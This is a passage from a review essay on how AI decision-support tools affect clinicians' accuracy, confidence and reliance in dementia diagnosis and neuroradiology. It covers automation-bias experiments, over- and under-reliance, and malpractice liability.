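However, the clinicians' average confidence was only about 65 out of 100 before they saw the tool and just under 70 afterwards, while more than three-quarters of their forecasts were correct. If the scale is read as a probability, they were underconfident at first, and the tool brought their confidence slightly closer to their actual accuracy. Their confidence also rose most, by 7 points, for patients with an extreme index, the group in which forecasts were most accurate. For example, the clinician assessing the 46-year-old man with an index of 0.06 was 55 out of 100 confident that his SCD would remain stable before seeing the tool and 80 afterwards,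 and it did remain stable over the 18 months of follow-up.

The same project tested the tool on current diagnoses as well as forecasts. *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Tool on Dementia Diagnostics* (2019) covers 747 patients with SCD, MCI or dementia who completed follow-up. The tool gave a likelihood index for each of five groups: Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia, dementia with Lewy bodies, frontotemporal dementia (which mainly affects behaviour and language) and SCD. Clinicians changed the diagnosed cause in 13% of cases, but accuracy did not change significantly. Their confidence rose by 3.0 points overall and by 7.2 points when they switched to the correct diagnosis.

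Studies outside neurology report similar increases in confidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* tested 21 participants who looked for early tooth decay on X-rays. AI support made their pattern of detection more like the AI's, and their confidence rose even in decisions that were wrong. More experienced participants showed no significant change in accuracy.

AI support improved examiners' accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners changed 91 decisions from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, a much better ratio than PredictND's 29 to 27. Their average confidence rose from 3.44 to 4.23 when they corrected an error and from 2.80 to 3.77 when they introduced one. The second increase was based on only 31 decisions and was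 not statistically significant, but there was no sign that examiners felt less sure when the AI led them to a wrong decision. Experiments that deliberately show clinicians wrong output test this more directly.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed cases

Brain-volume reports provide a clearer example of a threshold shift. To produce them, software measures regions of the brain on an MRI scan, compares them with those of healthy people, and colours the areas smaller than expected for the patient's age. Hedderich, Schmitz-Koep and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of normative brain volume reports on the diagnosis of neurodegenerative dementia*, gave such reports to two trainee neuroradiologists in Munich. Both read the scans of 112 consecutive memory clinic patients with and without the report, four weeks apart and in random order. The reference standard was an FDG-PET scan, which shows how much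 glucose each part of the brain uses. A nuclear medicine physician judged that 57 patients had a neurodegenerative disease, in which brain cells are progressively lost.

| | Cases found (of 57) | False alarms (of 55) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1, MRI only | 43 | 21 | 69% |
| Reader 1, with report | 33 | 8 | 71% |
| Reader 2, MRI only | 29 | 10 | 66% |
| Reader 2, with report | 32 | 10 | 69% |

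The same software affected the two trainees differently. Reader 1 became stricter about calling a case positive, and sensitivity fell from 0.75 to 0.58 while specificity rose from 0.62 to 0.85, both significant changes. Reader 1's accuracy barely changed, and Reader 1 was no more confident than before. Reader 2 kept about the same threshold and became significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

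The report also made the two readers agree more often about whether disease was present. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.30 to 0.56. Without the report, Reader 1 called 64 scans abnormal and Reader 2 called 39. With it, they called 41 and 42. Most of the added agreement came from Reader 1 calling fewer scans abnormal, and in doing so Reader 1 missed ten more of the patients with disease. Agreement on whether the pattern suggested Alzheimer's disease fell from 0.56 to 0.29.

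Whether Reader 1 improved depends on how common the disease is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 have a neurodegenerative disease, the same change in sensitivity and specificity would mean about 35 more missed cases and 189 fewer false alarms. If every patient has a PET scan anyway, missing a sign on MRI does little harm. If the MRI result determines who gets a PET scan, those 35 patients may wait years for a diagnosis. Hedderich and colleagues stress that higher specificity makes a positive report more trustworthy, but a family doctor deciding whom to refer might well prefer fewer missed cases.

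The software itself may have caused the stricter threshold. It compared patients with only 26 healthy people, perhaps too few to mark mild shrinkage as abnormal, and a reader could easily take a scan without coloured areas as proof of a healthy brain. PredictND had a similar weakness because its training data contrasted established Alzheimer's disease with controls, and someone who is only beginning to decline can resemble the controls more. It also had no forecasting model for other dementias, which accounted for 22 of the 63 progressions from MCI. These patients explain only part of the fall in sensitivity, which still dropped from 0.67 to 0.62 when Bruun and colleagues excluded everyone who developed another type of dementia.

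### Newer tools

StateViewer, a Mayo Clinic program, compares a patient's FDG-PET scan with thousands of earlier ones and can offer up to three possible diagnoses. Barnard, Botha and colleagues (2025), in *An FDG-PET-Based Machine Learning Framework to Support Neurologic Decision-Making in Alzheimer Disease*, tested it with clinicians reading scans. According to Patient Care Online (2025), clinicians using the tool had 3.3 ± 1.1 times the odds of a correct diagnosis and took nearly half the time.

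Multiplying the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.3 multiplies accuracy by less than 3.3. A clinician who diagnosed 60% of scans correctly unaided would reach 83%, and one who started at 80% would reach 93%. These are large improvements, but Mayo Clinic announced the result as "up to three times greater accuracy", which is impossible for anyone who was already right more than a third of the time.

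The test was also narrower than the announcement implies. StateViewer recognises nine types of dementia and identified the type in 88% of cases, but clinicians in the reader study only had to tell Lewy body dementia from posterior cortical atrophy, a syndrome that damages the back of the brain and impairs vision. According to an earlier Mayo Clinic account, the team chose this pair because both diseases affect similar regions and are hard to tell apart by eye, which made them ideal for demonstrating the software. The gain may be smaller for more familiar patterns. The review *The Evolving Role of FDG–PET in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* reports that clinicians working with StateViewer were more accurate than either the clinicians or the program alone, which PredictND's users never achieved.

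At the end of 2025, it was still not known how well StateViewer performed in ordinary clinics, and Rethemeier described it in *2025 Research Highlights* as early in its use. By then its output had reached some patients through research, because doctors at Mayo's Alzheimer's treatment clinic could review it at a weekly case conference.

*AI-Based EMG Reporting* (Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in neurology, though not in dementia. The trial, at a hospital in Haifa, tested INSPIRE, an AI system that interprets electrodiagnostic tests. These tests measure the electrical activity of muscles and how well nerves conduct signals. Doctors use them to find, for example, a trapped nerve in the wrist or damage to a nerve root in the back. INSPIRE is a group of cooperating chatbot programs that use a textbook and the patient's history to draft a diagnostic report.

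The trial assigned 200 patients at random, half to a report by a physician alone and half to an AI draft that a physician revised. The same three physicians worked in both groups, switching between them from day to day. Three other specialists scored each report's findings and diagnosis without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 0.94 out of 1 in both groups. The unrevised AI drafts scored 0.70.

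The physicians corrected poor drafts and maintained their own standard, which is encouraging for human supervision of AI, but the quality of their work did not improve. They rated the AI's suggestions 3.7 out of 5 for trust, but only 2.0 for efficiency and 1.7 for reducing their workload. Trust in a tool is different from confidence in a diagnosis, so INSPIRE does not show whether the physicians became more confident in their conclusions.

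These physicians had an average of 16.6 years of experience and averaged 0.94 unaided, which left little room for improvement. Gorenshtein and colleagues devised the score themselves, and the trial lasted a month at one clinic. The system used a GPT-4o-class model, and newer models have since surpassed it. A better model would probably need less correction, but it could improve report quality only slightly for doctors this experienced.

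### A gain that no neurologist produced

The largest improvement reported for dementia comes from a study in which, as far as its methods show, no clinician used the AI. In *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data*, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data from tens of thousands of people to estimate the probability of normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment, dementia and ten causes of dementia. Twelve neurologists reviewed 100 cases, with medical histories, test results and MRI scans, and scored each possible diagnosis from 0 to 100.

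Each neurologist's "AI-assisted" score was the average of the neurologist's own score and the model's probability. The paper describes no step in which the neurologists saw the model's output and judged the case again. If a neurologist gave Alzheimer's disease a score of 40 and the model gave it 80, the AI-assisted score was 60. A neurologist who saw the model's output might have stayed at 40, moved to 85 or ordered another test.

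The averages performed far better than the neurologists alone. Xue and colleagues measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The mean relative gain was 26.25% for the neurologists and 16.19% for seven neuroradiologists, who assessed 70 cases and whose scores the researchers averaged in the same way. For prion disease, a rare and rapidly fatal cause of dementia, the neurologists' gain was 73%. Since the area cannot exceed 1, the neurologists alone must have scored 0.58 or lower, which is close to guessing. Rare causes therefore pulled up the mean gain.

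The average improved on the neurologists' own assessments either because they and the model made partly different mistakes or because the model was simply better. The exercise doesn't show whether neurologists would over-rely on the model, how their confidence would change, or whether they would give it half the weight. In the chest X-ray experiment, a calculated combination did better than radiologists who saw the AI's output. The 26% figure is therefore better evidence for automatic averaging than for showing neurologists a prediction.

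The distinction is already missing from some of the literature. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, a 2026 review, cites an improvement of about 26% "when neurologists used AI assistance" to support using AI as an aid to clinicians. The same review found that only 8 of 71 studies of AI for diagnosing MCI compared it directly with physicians, so a single misread result can strongly affect the conclusions.

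### Why reader studies and clinic studies disagree

StateViewer's result comes from a reader study and PredictND's from working clinics, so the patients differ as well as the tools. Researchers often choose cases for a reader study because the diagnosis is well established or because two diseases are hard to tell apart. Clinics see whoever comes in, including people with several diseases or none. Hedderich and colleagues first tested brain-volume reports on preselected patients and found better accuracy and agreement. When they later tested the reports on consecutive patients, the gain in accuracy was too small to be statistically significant. They had expected this, but the two studies also used different readers.

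PredictND's high accuracy on stored data did not carry over to clinicians' diagnoses either. In *Data-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Dementia Using Multiclass Disease State Index Classifier*, which used records from one specialist clinic, the classifier alone had reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for each diagnostic group) of 82.3%. The later clinic study included few patients with the rarer dementias, where doctors most need help, so even a substantial improvement in diagnosing them would hardly have changed the overall accuracy. Turner, Stubbs and colleagues (2020), in *Potential New Approaches for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, report that it included 138 people with Alzheimer's disease, 34 with frontotemporal dementia, 23 with vascular dementia and 20 with dementia with Lewy bodies.

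Clinicians in practice also know more about a patient before they see the output. Hedderich's readers had an MRI scan and the patient's age and sex, so a measurement of brain volume could add information. The PredictND clinicians already had the patient's history, as well as the memory tests, scan and any spinal fluid results that the software used to calculate its index. Because of this overlap, a small effect in the clinic does not necessarily mean that clinicians ignored the tool.

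Room for improvement also varies with experience. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a randomised dermatology trial in which AI raised the accuracy of non-experts from 43.8% to 53.9%, and that of trainees from outside dermatology from 30.7% to 54.7%. A tool that does not help neurologists at a specialist memory clinic could still help a family doctor, but a trial among specialists cannot show that benefit.

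Clinic studies can miss real benefits because their reference diagnosis may be made too early, as it was for the woman with an index of 0.51, or may be wrong. A reader study can show clinicians every case with and without the prediction, in random order, which removes the second-look problem that affected PredictND. But it cannot reproduce a consultation, where a doctor who is unsure can ask a relative another question or see the patient again in six months.

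*Evaluation and Validation of a Precision Medicine Platform in Neurodegenerative Disease (PROMINENT)*, published in December 2025, describes the design of a study now under way at seven European memory clinics, but reports no results. At each clinic, two clinicians will work through the records of 50 patients step by step, as they would in practice, once with a decision support tool and once without. The study aims to find out whether the tool changes the tests and decisions leading to a diagnosis, and whether it changes clinicians' confidence. Unless the investigators also check the diagnoses against a reliable reference, they could find greater confidence, as the PredictND investigators did, without learning whether it was justified.

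## Over-reliance on wrong predictions

In the PredictND study, clinicians gave up 27 correct forecasts after seeing the tool's output, but they might have given up some of these on a second look even without it. To isolate the effect of wrong predictions, researchers select or invent outputs they know are wrong, show them to clinicians and check how the diagnoses change. Neurology has one detailed experiment of this kind, on brain aneurysms. Most of the other evidence comes from breast screening, chest radiology, pathology and general medicine.

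### False flags and missing flags

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what it fails to flag. Suppose the bookkeeper has an MRI scan of the arteries in her brain, and software outlines a harmless bend as a suspected aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall that can burst. A radiologist who would have recognised the bend unaided, but reports an aneurysm because of the outline, makes an error of commission. Now suppose she does have an aneurysm and the software marks nothing. A radiologist who overlooks it, but would have found it without the software, makes an error of omission.

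Anchoring means staying too close to the first estimate one receives, whatever its source. A neurologist can anchor on a colleague's referral letter that mentions Alzheimer's disease. Complacency is a lapse in checking. A radiologist is complacent if they stop following each artery to its end because the software usually finds the aneurysms. This is complacency even when the software is right and no harm results, but it makes an error of omission likely when the software misses something.

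Clinicians can also have good reasons for following an output that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a tool is right in nine out of ten cases where it disagrees with a neurologist, and the neurologist cannot tell which one it gets wrong. A neurologist who always defers to the tool will make one error in those ten cases, compared with nine for a neurologist who never defers. The one error counts as over-reliance, because the neurologist followed a wrong prediction, but the policy behind it was sensible. It would be automation bias only if the neurologist had evidence against the output, or could easily have found some, and failed to use it.

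### How researchers measure it

A common measure is the "negative consultation", in which a clinician who was right alone becomes wrong after seeing a wrong output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted these among 28 pathology specialists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI was a working program that made substantial errors on about half the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires.

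AI support improved the specialists' performance overall. But in about 7% of the assisted assessments, a specialist who had been right without AI moved their estimate to the wrong side of the 25% threshold after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

The 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. But as in the PredictND study, no group repeated the task without the AI, so some clinicians may have switched for other reasons.

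To measure anchoring, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and changes the answer to 30%, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically gave advice a weight of about 0.3, and family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk gave it 0.54. In the pathology experiment, specialists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. This may be reasonable, because a weight of about 0.5 is appropriate for good advice that is independent of one's own estimate. Time pressure increased the weight. It did not make pathologists abandon correct estimates for wrong AI advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

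The measured effect of wrong advice also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose clinicians diagnose 70% of cases correctly without advice, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but the gap between wrong and correct advice is 25 points. Several of the best-known experiments have no unaided condition, so their gaps include any benefit from correct advice.

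### Nine radiologists and twenty brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich tested nine radiologists with and without mdbrain, a commercial program that marks suspected aneurysms on MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Three were trainees with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were qualified radiologists, and three qualified neuroradiologists.

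The researchers selected 20 scans from a local practice that used the program routinely. The program had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there on ten scans. Five of these false positives were loops in a vessel, three were funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins, and two were small branching arteries. On the other ten, the program had marked real aneurysms and made no errors. Two senior neuroradiologists agreed on the correct answer for every scan.

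Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the program's marks and once without, an average of 45 days apart. In each session they had the marks for about half the scans, so they read some scans first with the marks and others first without them. They did not know the purpose of the study or how many marks were false. To build trust, the researchers first showed them five examples in which the program was right. When the radiologists had the marks, they looked at them before the original images. They rated each artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present), and recommended no follow-up, another MRI, or catheter angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the arteries.

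The first three rows of the table cover the falsely flagged vessels, with 30 ratings per group (ten scans, three readers). The remaining rows cover all 20 scans. Each cell gives the result without the AI, then with it.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly not present" | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
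| Catheter angiography recommended | 1 → 1 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Sensitivity (per aneurysm) | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity (per patient) | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |
| Mean reading time (seconds) | 228 → 164 | 157 → 126 | 154 → 118 |

When trainees used the AI, their confident "no aneurysm" ratings of the falsely flagged vessels fell from 63% to 23%, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI more than doubled. Both changes were statistically significant. The very experienced readers gave as many confident ratings as they had without the AI. Across all nine readers, most of the ratings that rose with the AI were for vessels the same reader had confidently called normal without it, as one would expect from automation bias.

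The vessels were difficult to judge. Even without the software, neuroradiologists were certain that no aneurysm was present in only 19 of 30 ratings. The program's false flags fell on places that people also find suspicious, and a trainee who already had doubts about such a vessel would more readily accept a false flag.

Across all readers, the program raised sensitivity from 88% to 97% and cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, while specificity stayed at 79%. Sensitivity rose most among the trainees, and the fall in their specificity was not statistically significant.

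Whether the extra aneurysms trainees find justify the extra scans they recommend depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have one, and take a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for AI detection from earlier research. Of 1,000 people scanned, 20 would have an aneurysm and the software would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 162 people without one, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. (The paper gives the positive predictive value as 11.3%, but that is the ratio of true flags to false ones.) If trainees reacted to these flags as they did in the experiment, they would find five or six more of the 18 flagged aneurysms and recommend about 65 extra MRI scans for people without one. These are rough estimates, because trainees who saw nine false flags for every true one would probably learn to doubt them.

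The study had only three people in each group, too few to establish that experienced neuroradiologists are not swayed by wrong predictions. The statistical tests treated ratings by the same few people as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The two senior neuroradiologists based their answers on the same MRI scans, and a catheter angiogram, the most reliable test, was available for only one patient. The readers knew they were looking for aneurysms, so they probably examined the arteries more carefully than they would on a busy shift.

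### Experienced readers in a mammography experiment

Experience gave less protection in breast radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI system's. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

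Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The results differ from Munich's partly because the studies made different comparisons. In Munich, each reader judged the same vessel with and without the flag. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones and did not report how the radiologists graded the mammograms unaided. The 37-point gap for very experienced radiologists therefore includes any help they got from correct suggestions. The two conditions also used different mammograms, and some may have been harder to grade.

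The tasks also differed. In Munich, the software could mislead readers only by pointing to disease that was not there. The closest situation in the study by Dratsch and colleagues is when suggestions were too high, which they also report separately. Their measure of how strongly these suggestions swayed readers was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones, so experience made a large difference there. The low score of 45.5% covers wrong suggestions of every kind and counts only the exact grade as correct, so a radiologist who was one step off was marked wrong in the same way as one who missed an obvious cancer.

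A wrong mark on an artery may also be easier to check than a wrong mammogram grade. The Munich readers could follow the marked vessel through neighbouring images and see that it was a loop, but a suggested grade for a whole mammogram gives the radiologist nothing specific to check. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when clinicians can easily check its output, but stresses that no study has tested this. If this is right, neurologists could more easily reject a wrong mark on a scan than a wrong dementia risk score, because they cannot yet know whether the patient will develop dementia.

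Neither experiment gives a realistic rate of harm, because radiologists don't usually see so many AI errors in practice. In the main mammography test, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and half the Munich scans had a false flag. Frequent errors could make readers more suspicious than they would normally be, in which case the experiments understate how often people follow any given wrong output. But they also give readers far more chances to be misled, so the total number of mistakes would be lower in a clinic.

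### When the software marks nothing

Kim and colleagues did not test scans on which the software had missed an aneurysm. This gap matters because many of their readers assumed that a commercial program must have been tuned for high sensitivity and were not very worried about what it might miss, but published sensitivities for aneurysm software range from 67% to 100%. Some readers said that the software encourages complacency and that radiologists should check every artery anyway.

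The best evidence on errors of omission again comes from breast screening. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers in England's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers viewed 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI program. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. The typical reader detected 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it. On these cases, the readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second with AI (0.44 compared with 0.47), which may mean they were searching slightly less actively.

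False flags had the opposite effect from the one in Munich. In the 14 cases with a false flag, specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so the readers raised fewer false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious on their own. The AI displayed three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers marked it as suspicious when using the AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers, even though the marks counted as false flags.

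A stricter threshold for recalling women in the AI round could explain both results. That round always came second, so familiarity with the task may also have contributed. With AI, the readers missed nearly half of the cancers in this group that they had found on their own.

The studies Sánchez reviewed include no comparable experiment on brain scans. The closest evidence is *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026), a survey of radiologists who use software to detect bleeding in the brain. Only four of 65 respondents said they looked less carefully when the software found nothing. This is reassuring only if radiologists can notice such a change in themselves. The breast readers' eye movements differed by about three fixations every 100 seconds, which a person is unlikely to notice. Whether radiologists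 look less carefully at unmarked scans matters at hospitals like Singapore General, where the software labels only suspected bleeds.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

A neurologist who asks a chatbot about a difficult case gets a diagnosis with reasons, which is harder to check against an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a trial of how physicians handle errors in such answers. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and was published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. It was not specific to neurology, and all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

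The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group used them.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. Assessors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's preferred diagnosis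 was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

The 14-point average loss may understate the effect of flawed advice. The registration implies that the average covers all six cases, but only three contained inserted errors. If the loss was confined to those three, it averaged about 28 points across them. However, the trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from good advice helping one group.

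The trial also had no group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that it did not make these physicians immune to wrong answers. Other safeguards may help. In the later trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when an accuracy rating accompanied each answer. Newer models have since overtaken the chatbots in both trials. They make different mistakes, and probably fewer on cases like these, but the trials concern how physicians respond to a wrong answer, however often one occurs.

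### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial by Qazi and colleagues that any misleading information would have had this effect. On that view, the physicians would also have done worse if the same errors had appeared in a textbook or a consultant's note, so the result is weak evidence of an effect specific to automation. The trial did not test this, because both groups received their advice from a chatbot.

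An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), did vary the apparent source of the advice. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

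The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. Accuracy depended on whether the advice was right. The published figures imply that radiologists diagnosed about half the cases correctly after wrong advice and about 90% after correct advice, while the other physicians diagnosed roughly 38% and 75% correctly. Physicians were less confident when they relied on wrong advice.

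These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Doctors also follow wrong advice labelled as a colleague's, so a fall in accuracy after a wrong AI output does not show that people place special trust in machines. But the difference between labels came fairly close to statistical significance among the non-radiologists (p = 0.08), and the study could have missed a modest effect. The support is also limited because people wrote the advice, so its errors were the kind that people make. A real program might make stranger mistakes that doctors find easier to spot, or present its mistakes more fluently.

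Even if the label does not matter, doctors receive advice from colleagues and from software in different ways. Gaube and colleagues point out that a doctor usually looks at the case before asking a colleague, and the two can then discuss it. Software often gives its answer first, and the doctor may then search for findings that fit. Software can also advise on every patient, while few neurologists have a colleague who comments on every scan. A doctor who is equally likely to follow wrong advice from either source may therefore be misled much more often by software. The label experiment cannot measure this, because it presented all the advice at the same point and in the same way.

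Gaube and colleagues also classify some doctors as especially susceptible to wrong advice. In their experiment, 28% of radiologists and 42% of other physicians were wrong both times they received wrong advice, while 28% and 17%, respectively, were right both times. With only two such cases per doctor, chance could produce much of this pattern. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled by each wrong suggestion, about a quarter would be wrong both times and a quarter right both times. The experiment is better evidence that doctors in general follow wrong advice than that some are especially susceptible to it.

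### The legal risk of disagreeing

A doctor can act on an AI flag without believing it. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding for legal reasons, even when they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when a report mentions an AI finding, and that the radiologist then has to justify disagreeing with it. Some of these comments came from the more experienced readers, who had not changed their recommendations in response to false flags in the experiment. In a clinic, where a patient could sue, they might order the extra scan. Their judgement of the artery would be the same, so this would not be automation bias.

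Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to detect brain bleeds. Of these, 21 felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software, and one wrote that it could "frame" them. Yet only two said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their own first impression.

In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' judgements of radiologists. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits, including one in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When the case description did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

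Jurors may have had a reason beyond excessive faith in machines to side with the patient when the AI found a bleed that the radiologist missed. If software found the bleed, it must have been visible in the scan, and a careful radiologist might have been expected to see it. The detection is weaker evidence if the software is often wrong, and jurors took its error rate into account. Telling them the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong, reduced support for the patient from a half to a third when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI is perfect.

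How the radiologist used the AI also affected the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that the AI had correctly flagged on a scan. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

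These studies cover only cases in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, or both were wrong. They do not include patients who had an unnecessary scan because a radiologist accepted an incorrect AI flag. Such patients usually suffer less harm and have less reason to sue, so accepting a flag looks safer for the radiologist even when it is probably wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and further tests as a result.

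The participants judged written descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court. According to Sánchez, the first negligence cases that may involve AI have now reached the claims body of England's National Health Service. Doctors can face claims for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Nobody has yet measured whether the fear of being sued makes them order more tests after an AI flag.

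## Under-reliance on correct predictions, and ways to improve reliance

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct prediction. A radiologist who has learned to doubt a tool's flags will follow fewer wrong ones, but may also dismiss a flag that marks a real bleed. Under-reliance is hard to spot in practice because overlooking a bleed despite a correct flag is the same mistake doctors made before the software existed.

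### How reducing one error can increase the other

Suppose a tool and a neurologist disagree about whether each of 100 patients with MCI will develop dementia. The tool is right about 70 of the patients. The neurologist cannot tell which 70, and adopts the tool's forecast 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Neurologist follows the tool | Neurologist does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
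| Tool is right (70 patients) | 42 correct | 28 errors (under-reliance) |
| Tool is wrong (30 patients) | 18 errors (over-reliance) | 12 correct |

The neurologist makes 46 errors. If the neurologist follows the tool 80% of the time after a talk about its strengths, under-reliance errors fall to 14, but over-reliance errors rise to 24. A talk about its failures would have the opposite effect. A general change in trust reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the neurologist has to get better at telling the tool's correct predictions from its wrong ones. A neurologist who followed 80% of the correct predictions and 40% of the wrong ones would make 26 errors.

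Someone who always followed the tool would make 30 errors, which is worse than 26 but better than 46 or 38. A neurologist who cannot recognise the tool's errors at all would therefore do best to always follow it.

### The argument for deferring to the model

Some people conclude from such figures that clinicians should simply adopt the answer of a more accurate model. The argument needs four premises:

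1. The model is more accurate than the clinician on the patients in question.
2. Clinicians cannot recognise the model's errors well enough for their overrides to do more good than harm.
3. The model's errors are not so much more harmful than the clinician's that they cancel out its higher accuracy.
4. The model can give every answer that the patient's case might require.

If all four are true, a clinician who overrides the model makes patients worse off on average. People disagree about whether all four are true for a given tool and clinic.

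A clinician can be less accurate than a model overall and still override it usefully, as the neurologist with 26 errors does. Clinicians often have information that the model lacks. The clinical history that helped the chest radiologists included vital signs and laboratory results, which Agarwal and colleagues say are hard to obtain for training AI, for legal and logistical reasons. The AI's predictions helped when those radiologists were unsure and did harm when they were confident, which favours deferring to the AI in some cases and not in others. PredictND's results also support this, since when the tool's index was very high or very low, the tool alone made about half as many errors as the clinicians using it.

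The third premise matters because a missed bleed and a false alarm lower accuracy equally. The fourth premise does not hold for tools that can give only certain diagnoses. For example, neuropacs has no category for Lewy body dementia, so a neurologist who always deferred to it would misdiagnose every patient with that disease.

### Brain scans in 67 Moscow hospitals

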